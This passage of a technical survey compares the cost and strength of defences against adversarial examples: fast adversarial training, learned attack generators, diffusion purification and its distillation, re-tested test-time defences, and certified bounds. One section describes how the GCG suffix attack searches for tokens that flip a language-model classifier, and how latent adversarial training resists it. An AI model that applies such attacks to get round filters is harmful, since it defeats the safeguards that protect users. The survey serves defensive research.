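| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 | 17.0% | 28,575 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 | 19.8% | 28,573 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 | 13.5% | 8,293 |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 | 14.9% | 8,109 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 | 16.3% | 8,129 |
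| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 | 18.8% | 8,163 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 | 18.7% | 10,000 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 | 10.2% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 | 19.9% | 11,463 |

The best one-step methods nearly match PGD in much less time. LIET, which removes label information during training, was half a point behind PGD with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and took 37% of the time. It matched PGD with averaged weights on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM, one of the simplest methods, only draws the random start from a range wider than the budget and adjusts the step size. It was within 3 points of PGD on CIFAR-10 and within 1 point on Tiny-ImageNet, and took less than a third of the time on both.

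Pan and Yao write that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but this depends on the version of PGD. Averaging the weights raised PGD's score on CIFAR-10 by 6 points with almost no extra computation. The one-step methods also used averaging, so the fair comparison is with averaged PGD, which none of them beat on CIFAR-10. Pan also helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

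The table understates how often one-step training collapses, because the researchers kept the network from each run's best epoch, judged by PGD accuracy on held-out images. In Pan's runs with the same set-up, plain FGSM collapsed at around epoch 20, so its score of 37.3% probably comes from a network saved before then. If so, about 80 of the 100 epochs were wasted. Some methods also gave inconsistent results. ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, and NuAT fell from near the top on CIFAR-10 to last among these methods on Tiny-ImageNet.

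Some methods designed to be fast still need a lot of time or memory. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at nearby points, which requires extra backward passes. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD. FGSM-PGI, which stores a change for every image, needed 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory on the same dataset, compared with 4.6 for PGD with averaged weights.

Pan's method with resets slightly outperformed the other fast methods in the benchmark. Its accuredacy under AutoAttack was 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 50.5%, 26.9% and 19.8% for PGD with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the simpler fast methods and about 2 hours for PGD. No resets occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there came from the new loss.

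### Training a network to attack

The methods described so far search for a new attack on every image in every epoch. An alternative is to share the work of searching across images by training a second network, called a generator, to produce attacks from patterns that work on many of them.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, tested this with generators that output a whole distribution of changes for each image. Their method replaces the worst single change in the min-max problem with the worst distribution p:

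max over p of E_p [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λH(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without this term, the worst distribution would put all its probability on a single change, as in ordinary adversarial training. In the simplest version, each pixel's change is ε tanh(μ + σr), where r is random noise. The tanh function keeps the change within the budget ε, and μ and σ control its centre and spread.

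The direct approach searches for the best μ and σ separately for each image. Dong and colleagues used seven steps with five random samples in each, which takes 35 gradients per image, compared with 7 for seven-step PGD. The generator takes an image and outputs μ and σ directly, and it trains alongside the classifier, as the learned attacker in NN50 did. The results below are for CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack in the test.

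| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time compared with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 48.3% | 1 |
| Separate search for each image | 86.9% | 50.6% | nearly 5 times as long |
| Generator | 87.8% | 50.0% | slightly over half |

The generator kept most of the gain in robustness with roughly a tenth of the computation of the separate search. Dong and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss comes from the generator's limited capacity, since one network has to learn suitable attacks for every image. This loss is an amortisation gap like the one in amortised inference. The gap was larger against an undefended network, which still classified 9% of images correctly under the generators' attacks but none under PGD or the separate search. Against adversarially trained networks, the generators were about as strong as PGD.

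Amortising the search still requires gradients. A generator that sees only the image produces poor attacks, so Dong and colleagues also gave theirs the classifier's gradient at the clean image and at an FGSM-attacked version of it. By the earlier count, these two gradients take 4 units and the classifier's update takes 3, for a total of 7 units plus the generator's own computation. Training with seven-step PGD takes 17. One-step training from a random start takes 5, so this kind of generator is slower than the fast methods that appeared in the same year. Its advantage over them would have to come from more varied attacks.

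A learned optimiser is closer to an ordinary search, but it replaces PGD's fixed rule of moving each pixel by the sign of its gradient with a network that takes the gradient and outputs the next change. An earlier method, L2L ("learning to learn"), trains such a network to produce a single change for each image. Dong and colleagues could not reproduce its reported results. In their set-up, L2L reached 48.6% under PGD with 20 steps, compared with 52.0% for the generator of distributions. In FGSM-SDI, which You and Lee survey, a generator chooses the starting point and a gradient step then finishes the attack, which can correct the generator's mistakes.

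On handwritten digits, NN50 did no better than a defence trained on a much simpler attack. When Arce and colleagues trained the classifier on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks with random noise, it scored 0.96 on clean images and 0.67 under PGD at a budget of 2, compared with 0.96 and 0.60 for NN50. In the regression tasks under PGD, NN50 had a smaller error than the mixture of hand-designed attacks on wine quality (0.90 against 1.09) but a larger error on energy efficiency (3.71 against 2.93). A learned attacker is therefore most attractive when the designer doesn't know what kind of attack to simulate, or when each simulated attack is slow. For example, a generator could save far more time with the simulated spammer, which has to score every available change to every message, than it does with images.

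If a learned attack generator consistently misses some attacks, the classifier never trains on them, and the training loss does not reveal the gap. A search does not have this weakness because it starts afresh on each image and uses the current classifier, while a generator adapts only gradually as the classifier changes. The generator can also settle on a few similar attacks, which the classifier may learn to recognise, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. The entropy term helps by rewarding variety. As with one-step training, the remedy for both problems is to test regularly with a multi-step search.

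### Larger networks and more data

The networks in the benchmark are small, and larger ones trained on more images are considerably more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training data. They found that earlier record-holders had divided their computation badly among these factors. With a better balance, they beat the previous record on CIFAR-10 using 20% less computation in training and 70% less per prediction. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the old record.

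The same formulas predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at around 90%. People who looked at the attacked images also seemed to reach only about 90%, because some changes within the budget alter what a small picture appears to show. Later in 2024, *MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, raised the best score from 73.7% to 75.3% without more adversarial training. It added an operation that suppresses small variations in the finished network's internal activations.

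Some of the progress may come from the data. According to Pan and Yao, leading entries on public robustness rankings increasingly train on hundreds of millions of artificial images. If the program that generates these images produces some that closely match the test images, the scores will overstate how robust the network is on new ones. The benchmark bans extra data for this reason, but the ban also makes its results a poor guide to the best accuracy a designer with a large budget could reach.

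The need for larger networks also weakens the case for moving the work into training, because it moves some of the computation back to prediction time. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to be robust. The computation in a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a network ten times the size takes about ten times as much computation for every prediction, for as long as the classifier is in use, even if hardly anyone attacks it. Claims that adversarial training doesn't slow prediction are based on comparing networks of the same size.

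### Language models as classifiers

People also use large language models as classifiers, for instance to filter spam or harmful requests. Attacks on them are harder to simulate because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), which an attacker cannot change by a small amount. A standard attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the text and repeatedly revises it. In each round, it uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, runs the model on many candidates and keeps the best. Doing this for every training example takes a lot of compute.

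Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text by attacking the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. These numbers can change gradually, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other methods on three language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each cell gives the share of GCG attacks that succeeded, followed by the computation per training step in trillions of operations.

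| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 / – | 0.99 / – | 0.97 / – |
| R2D2 (attacks on the text) | 0.58 / 3,750 | 0.35 / 331 | 0.19 / 162 |
| Continuous (attacks on the input embeddings) | 0.08 / 185 | 0.35 / 76 | 0.19 / 32 |
| Latent (attacks on internal activations) | 0.02 / 167 | 0.10 / 66 | 0.14 / 29 |
| He and colleagues' method | 0.15 / 140 | 0.26 / 39 | 0.33 / 20 |

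Latent training took less computation than training on text attacks and worked better against GCG, even though GCG is a text attack. On the largest model, it took less than a twentieth of the computation of R2D2, a method that keeps a pool of text attacks and refreshes them during training. Longer training might improve R2D2, but it would also widen the gap in computation. An attacker who can set internal activations freely is more powerful than one who can only change the text, so learning to resist the stronger attack seems to give much of the protection needed against the weaker one. All the attacks in the test came at the end of the text, where the training had prepared the model for them.

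Among these three models, the larger ones were more robust after latent training. But Llama has nearly six times as many parameters as Pythia, and each training step took nearly six times as much computation. Predictions would also take more computation, in about the same proportion. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models need fewer attacked examples to become robust but more computation in total.

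Searching for attacks still uses the most computation, even in latent training. He et al. estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the total. They reduced this by running the search on a copy of the model with 25% of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed, then applying the resulting attack to the full model. They chose which neurons to keep by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the neuron affects the loss.

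On Pythia, the thinned copy cut the computation per step by about 20%, but the success rate of GCG rose from 0.26 to 0.33. Removing half of the neurons raised the success rate to 0.89, because attacks on the copy no longer worked on the full model, so training on them did little to protect it. The choice of neurons mattered as much as the number, since removing a random 25% gave a success rate of 0.95, almost as high as with no defence.

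Their method also trains only a small correction to the activations in one layer. The correction has to cover many tokens. When it covered only the last one, GCG succeeded 61% of the time on Pythia, because attention carried the effects of the other altered tokens into the final answer. Covering the last 20 tokens lowered this to 26%. Corrections in the last layers worked badly, probably because the attack had already spread through the model.

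Together, the two changes reduced computation by an average of 29.6% compared with latent training, ranging from 16% on Llama to 41% on Qwen. The time per step fell by 13–32% and peak memory by 57–74%. But robustness clearly fell too, and GCG succeeded more than twice as often on all three models. The increase was larger still for random strings of tokens on Qwen, which succeeded at a rate of 0.38, compared with 0.06 for latent training. The method makes most sense when the hardware doesn't have enough memory for full latent training.

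### Why updating fewer parameters saves little time

Many developers adapt large models by updating only a small fraction of the parameters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) suggests that this can work well for robustness. Its method, SAFT, updated less than 5% of the parameters of three pretrained image networks. One of them, ViT-B, was more robust under all four attacks than with full adversarial training, though SAFT updated only 3.6% of its parameters. The other two were about a point less robust than with full adversarial training. The paper suggests that updating fewer parameters keeps the network from overfitting to the attacks used in training.

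Updating fewer parameters does not reduce computation proportionally. Freezing a parameter avoids computing its gradient, but the program still has to run the whole network forward and carry gradients back through it, both for the update and for every attack step. By the earlier count, ten-step adversarial training takes 23 units of computation per batch, and only 1 of those is for parameter gradients, so freezing every parameter would save about 4%. SAFT may save even less if the chosen parameters are scattered through the network and the program computes all the gradients before discarding most of them.

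In the language-model experiments, continuous adversarial training took 10–14% more computation per step than latent training, even though it updated less than 1% of each model's parameters and latent training updated all of them. This is probably because attacks on the input embeddings, used in continuous training, have to pass through every layer at each step, while latent training's attacks on internal activations can skip the earlier layers.

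A rough calculation supports this. Suppose both methods use eight attack steps and update the model on one clean and one attacked version of each text. With almost all parameters frozen, continuous training takes 8 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 20 units of compute. If the latent attack enters a quarter of the way through the model, each attack step takes 1.5 units, and latent training takes 8 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 18. Continuous training therefore uses 11% more compute. The attack accounts for 12 of the 18 units in latent training, which matches the two-thirds that He and colleagues estimate.

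Updating fewer parameters mainly reduces memory use, because the program stores gradients and other training state only for the parameters it changes. It saves a larger share of the computation when the attack itself takes little computation. With a single attack step, training takes 5 units of computation per batch, so freezing the parameters would save up to 20%.

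## Can a slow defence be distilled into a fast one?

Purification approximates the aware rule by replacing its sum over possible originals with a single term, p(y | x̂), where x̂ is the purifier's one restored input and an ordinary classifier supplies the label. In the "prize" and "seminar" example, the original had a 2/3 chance of containing only "prize". A purifier that picked the more likely original would delete "seminar", and the classifier would then give a spam probability of 0.9, while the aware rule gives 0.67. Under the payoffs of Dalvi and colleagues, a filter using this purifier would block the message, while one using the aware rule would deliver it.

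Generative classifiers stay closer to the full reasoning. They model what inputs in each class look like. For each class, the classifier searches for the example its model can produce that best matches the input, then picks the class with the best match. If each search takes 50 gradient steps, a prediction takes 500 forward and backward passes with ten classes and 50,000 with a thousand. Croce, Gowal and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, excludes models that optimise during prediction, including two generative classifiers from 2019.

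### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. It can generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which uses such models to process each image in three steps.

1. It adds noise to the received image: x(t*) = √α x' + √(1 − α) ε. Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t* rises from 0 to 1.
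2. The diffusion model removes the noise in steps of 0.001, from t* down to 0. Each step takes one run of the network and adds a little fresh noise.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The added noise masks the attack. At t* = 0.1, with the usual noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. An attack with a budget of 8/255 moves each pixel by at most about 0.06 on that scale. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as the noise increases. But too much noise erases what the picture shows, and the model may produce a convincing picture of something else. The best noise levels in their CIFAR-10 tests were between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

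The restored image is in effect a random draw from a distribution over originals that includes no model of the attacker. Nie and colleagues also tried a version closer to Bayes' rule, which weighed how natural each candidate original looked against its distance from the received image. This version classified 38.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 70.6% for DiffPure. It worked best when the distance had almost no weight, so treating the attack as Gaussian noise around the original did not help.

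At t* = 0.1, the diffusion network runs 100 times for each image. On a V100 graphics processor, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. Classifying an ImageNet photograph took 0.062 seconds without purification and 17.14 seconds with it at t* = 0.15. The PGD training run in Pan and Yao's benchmark took as long as about 660 CIFAR-10 predictions with purification, although it used different hardware and a smaller classifier.

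In return, the defender does not have to choose a type of attack in advance. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a network trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Against those attacks, DiffPure scored 70% and the trained network 49%. Against attacks that limit the Euclidean distance instead, the scores were 71% and 19%, and against attacks that slightly warp the image, they were 55% and 5%.

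The measured robustness of a purifier depends heavily on whether the attacker takes the purifier into account.

| Dataset and budget | Clean | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack on the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.6% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.8% | 67.0% | 40.9% |

Attacks on the classifier alone had almost no effect, because the purifier removed them. Adaptive attacks, which also compute gradients through the purifier, lowered accuracy by 18 and 27 points.

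### Training a one-step copy

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a slower teacher's output with less computation. For diffusion models, a common method is consistency distillation. It uses a deterministic form of denoising, in which every noisy image follows a fixed path back to a clean one. The student f takes any point on the path and outputs the path's clean end, so it should satisfy

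f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s)

for any two noise levels t and s on the same path. During training, the program adds noise to an image, has the teacher remove one step's worth, runs the student on both versions, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. At zero noise, the student has to return its input unchanged. Agreement between neighbouring noise levels then carries the right answer up to the noisier ones. Once trained, a single run of the student can replace the whole chain of denoising steps.

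Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, point out a problem with using this for purification. A path that passes through a noisy attacked image leads back to the attacked image, so a perfect student would restore the attack as well. Their purifier, OSCP, trains on a different path:

z_t = √α z + √(1 − α) (ε + δ)

Here z is the clean image in the compressed form that the teacher, Stable Diffusion, works with, and δ is a damaging change from a ten-step PGD attack on a ResNet-50 classifier. δ fades along with the noise, so the path ends at the clean image. A second loss term penalises the distance between the student's output and z. Training used 20,000 batches of four images, drawn from 40,000 ImageNet photographs. It includes an inner search for δ, so OSCP is partly a form of adversarial training.

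At prediction time, OSCP compresses the received image, adds noise, runs the student once and decompresses the result. An edge map of the received image guides the student to keep the main shapes.

DBLP, from Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), changes how the attack's share of the training input varies with the noise. In OSCP, that share grows with the noise, even though adding noise at prediction time dilutes the attacked image and shrinks the attack's share. DBLP sets the share so that the training input at the noisiest point matches a real attacked image with noise added. It uses the same teacher and number of training batches as OSCP, with 100-step PGD attacks on ResNet-50.

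The table compares the purifiers on ImageNet. The classifier is ResNet-50 except in the fourth row. Diff-PGD is an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, and both papers ran it for ten steps. The DiffPure figures come from the two distillation papers.

| Test | DiffPure | OSCP | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 73.0% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Diff-PGD, 8/255 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
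| Diff-PGD, 8/255, on the classifier ViT-B | 16.6% | 34.1% | 38.2% |
| Time per image, as measured by Lei and colleagues | about 11 s | about 0.1 s | – |
| Time per image, as measured by Huang and colleagues | about 53 s | about 0.8 s | about 0.2 s |

In its own paper's measurements, each student is many times as fast as DiffPure, about 110 times for OSCP and 265 times for DBLP. The two papers' timings for the same purifier differ by a factor of five to eight, so only timings within a row can be meaningfully compared.

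The AutoAttack figures are weak evidence of robustness. DiffPure scores 73.0% here but scored 40.9% in the adaptive test by Nie and colleagues, which used the same budget and type of classifier, probably because Lei and colleagues attacked the classifier alone. DBLP's similar score suggests that it was tested the same way. Diff-PGD is a better test of robustness, and both students did better under it than their slow predecessor.

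But a ten-step attack is short. Lei and colleagues also computed each attack gradient from a single noise draw because the student network is deterministic. The purifier still adds random noise before running the student, so averaging over several draws might have strengthened the attack.

When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising with deterministic denoising, the kind that consistency distillation copies, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Either the randomness protects the classifier or it makes the classifier harder to attack with gradients. In both cases, a student without that randomness needs its own strong test.

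Designers can also use some of the saved time to do more work on each input. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) runs a one-step model inside a search that repeatedly adjusts the model's starting vector for each received image.

### Were the slow defences worth copying?

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative calculation on each input, then compared each with the same classifier without the defence. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 in the second row.

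| What the defence does at prediction time | Time compared with the classifier alone | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in a late layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the activations in each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
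| Changes the image until altered copies get similar answers | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one step towards what a second network considers clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Takes ten steps towards what a second network considers clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Changes the image until altered copies have similar features | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it, averaging ten attempts | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

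Every reported figure was too high. (Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% in the second row by repeating the original, weaker test. The original paper reported 50%.) In the five cases where the classifier was already robust, the extra computation never helped. Accuracy fell in four of them, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, although the smallest differences could be due to chance in a test of about 1,000 images.

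The fourth defence could not have worked, because it makes the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen without ever changing that label. It changes only the confidence scores, which many attacks use to guide their search. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the predicted label, the defence's advantage disappeared.

The last defence in the table is the most similar to DiffPure and the only one with a large real gain. It raised an undefended classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, but that is well below what adversarial training achieves in a single forward pass.

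DiffPure's score has also fallen in later tests. Nie and colleagues reported about 71% on CIFAR-10 with WRN-70-16, a large classifier. The comparison by Huang and colleagues lists 42.2% with the same classifier, though possibly with different settings, and shows how the score depends on the type of attack.

| Defence, on CIFAR-10 | Limit on each pixel | Limit on the total change | Limit on Euclidean distance |
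|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| DBLP | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

The adversarially trained network does clearly better against the attack it trained on and much worse against the other two. On these figures, a diffusion purifier is worth copying when the designer does not know what kind of change to expect. If the designer does know, adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy without a purifier.

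### How slow defences mislead their testers

Randomness in a defence makes an attack's gradients unreliable. The attacker computes a gradient for one draw of noise, but the defence uses a different draw next time, so part of each step is wasted. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Croce and colleagues used 200 draws per step against the last defence in their table.

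Averaging over random draws makes a slow defence take much longer to test. An attack on DiffPure with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 purifications for each image. At 10.5 seconds each, these would take about six hours per CIFAR-10 image if run one at a time, not counting the time to compute gradients. Nie and colleagues therefore tested 512 images instead of the full test set.

A long calculation also makes the gradient hard to compute. The attacker has to carry it back through every network run, and a straightforward program keeps the intermediate results of all the runs in memory. The gradient can also vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps shrinks it by 10%, only about 0.003% of it remains, and if each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers failed because of vanishing or exploding gradients,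 high memory use and the purifiers' randomness.

Testers often use an approximate gradient instead. The simplest approximation treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, which can misdirect the attack when the purifier makes many changes. To attack the defence that takes 518 times as long as its classifier, Croce and colleagues averaged gradients over the intermediate images it produced. With 1,000 attack steps, this reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%. For diffusion models, *NADD* (2026) describes a closer approximation, in which the attacker denoises in fewer, longer steps.

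Other programs compute the exact gradient but save memory by recalculating intermediate results when needed. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that random, iterative purifiers are particularly vulnerable to attacks that use accurate gradients.

Even with exact gradients, an attack can stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images of web-shop pages, then extended the attack to 180 steps, with one restart, on 20 of the pages. One purifier's accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points and a second purifier's by 15. With so few pages, the 15-point estimate is imprecise (the paper's interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points), but it suggests that the second purifier is less robust than it appeared under the shorter attack.

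Reusing attacks on the bare classifier can also give misleading results. AutoAttack stops improving an attack once the classifier gives a wrong answer, so the change may be only just large enough to fool the classifier, and a purifier can easily undo it. If the attack fails, the standard program returns the original image, so the tester may end up testing the defence on clean inputs. At a budget of 8/255, OSCP scored 74.3% under AutoAttack but about 66% under plain PGD, which is a related warning sign because PGD is normally the weaker attack.

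Some defences don't get adaptive testing because they are slow. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) compared several ways to purify sound recordings, but left one out of the adaptive test because it needs three diffusion passes per evaluation. Distilled purifiers are much easier to test, and take less computation for a real attacker to attack, because the gradient passes through one run of the student instead of a hundred.

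### Cheaper changes at prediction time

Some newer defences avoid a separate generative model. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called REAL, which builds on the observation that classifiers are often very confident when they mislabel attacked images. REAL first changes the input to make the classifier less certain, then changes it again to make the classifier more certain, in the hope of reaching the right label. Like most of the defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, it still runs an iterative search on every input. The high confidence it relies on was observed under standard attacks, which did not try to avoid it. Ma and colleagues found that weaker attacks leave the classifier less certain, so an attacker who knows the defence could try to make the classifier choose a wrong label with ordinary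 confidence.

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift copies of the image by up to d pixels in each direction, compute the network's features for each copy, shift the features back into alignment and average them. An attack is fitted to one exact position of the image, so its effects on the copies partly cancel. If the effects were uncorrelated, averaging N copies would shrink them by a factor of √N.

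Shifts of up to d pixels give (2d + 1)² copies, which is 9 for one pixel and 49 for three. In the CIFAR-10 test, the averaging happens just before the final layer, so each copy needs almost a full forward pass, although the passes can run in parallel. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 46.4% under 100-step PGD without the defence and 55.2% with it. When the attacker knew every shift and used the gradients from every copy, the defended network scored 52.4%, keeping about two-thirds of the gain. That attack took eight times as long to prepare. Under AutoAttack, the defence raised accuracy from 44.1% to 49.8%, but Lao and colleagues give no result for a fully informed version of that attack.

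Robust Feature Inference adds no computation at prediction time. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, treat a network as a set of features φ(x) followed by a final layer that gives each class c a score β_c · φ(x). They run the training data through the network and find the independent directions in which the features vary. Each direction u, with variance λ, gets a score for each class:

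λ (β_c · u)²

The method keeps the highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the others from the final layer's weights. Suppose a class has a weight of 0.5 on a direction with variance 4, and a weight of 1 on a direction with variance 0.1. The directions score 1.0 and 0.1, so the method would drop the second one first. That direction contributes little to classifying ordinary images, but a small change along it moves the class score twice as much as an equal change along the first.

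The designer makes this change once, after training, without adding parameters or prediction time. It is therefore another example of amortisation, although Singh and colleagues call it a test-time defence. They report consistent gains over the original networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, under adaptive attacks and attacks transferred from other models. The modified network has no added randomness or iteration, so standard gradient attacks test it properly. But the method changes only the final layer, so it cannot repair features that an attack has distorted along the directions it keeps.

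## Can a fast prediction come with a guarantee?

Testing robust accuracy shows only that the attacks someone tried have failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the label a classifier gives to a particular input. If the classifier can certify its label for x' with a budget ε, every input within ε of x' gets the same label. Those inputs include the original if the attacker stayed within the budget, so the classifier doesn't need a list of originals or an attack model.

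So an attacker within the budget cannot turn a correctly classified input into one that is both certified and wrong. But if the classifier was already wrong about the original input, the certificate only guarantees that it makes the same mistake on nearby inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) therefore stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

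Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and can certify at a given budget. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit (*LiST*, 2026). For example, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 65.1% and an accuracy of 68.4% under AutoAttack. The network's true robust accuracy on those test images lies between these two figures.

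### Checking each input exactly

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on and off, the network is a linear function, and finding the worst change to the input is easy. But n neurons have up to 2^n on-off combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking such a network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always fast.

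The Reluplex method extends the simplex algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time, and considers the on and off cases separately only when these repairs fail. Katz and colleagues used it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have up to 10^90 combinations of on and off states. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in one hidden layer. The checks on these larger networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

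Today's best verifiers start with a quick calculation that bounds the network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into parts, for instance by fixing one neuron as on or off, and bound each part separately. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on thirteen such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks they were tested on ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the time limit for a single check ranged from 20 to 480 seconds in the test sets that state one.

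Results on the largest network are weak evidence of what is feasible in general, because some of its tests let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once.

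Even 20 seconds is too long for a classifier that must answer in milliseconds, so researchers have looked for ways to do most of the computation before an input arrives.

### Training with bounds

Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on five adversarially trained networks, and it certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds for any of them. Certified training instead trains the network to pass a simple check, usually interval bound propagation, which replaces every input value with the range an attacker could give it and then computes the resulting range for each neuron, layer by layer.

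A neuron with inputs of 0.6 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5 has a weighted sum of 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. If an attacker can move each input by up to ε = 0.1, the sum is lowest, at 0.1, when the first input falls to 0.5 and the second rises to 0.4. The opposite changes give the highest sum, 0.7. The ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the neuron passes the range from 0.1 to 0.7 to the next layer. In general, the sum can move in either direction by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Each layer needs one multiplication for the middle of the ranges and another for their widths, so the check takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

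These limits are exact for a single neuron, but errors appear when several neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose this neuron gives the score for the true class, and a neuron with the same weights and a bias of −0.6 gives the score for the only other class. The second score is 0.1 lower whatever the attacker does, so the label never changes. But interval propagation treats the two scores as independent. It subtracts the highest value of the second, 0.6, from the lowest value of the first, 0.1, and gets a worst-case gap of −0.5, so the check fails even though the prediction is robust.

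Certified training computes the loss from these worst-case scores. In the example, this gives a log loss of 0.97, while the true worst case is 0.64. To lower the computed loss, training has to narrow the ranges, most directly by shrinking the weights. This also makes the network less sensitive to real differences between classes, so accuracy on clean inputs falls. The problem is worse in deeper networks because the errors grow with each layer. Tighter bounds reduce these errors, but networks trained with them have generally done worse. According to research that Melis and colleagues cite, tighter bounds can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

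The best recent methods mix the interval loss with the loss on an attacked input:

α L_interval + (1 − α) L_attack

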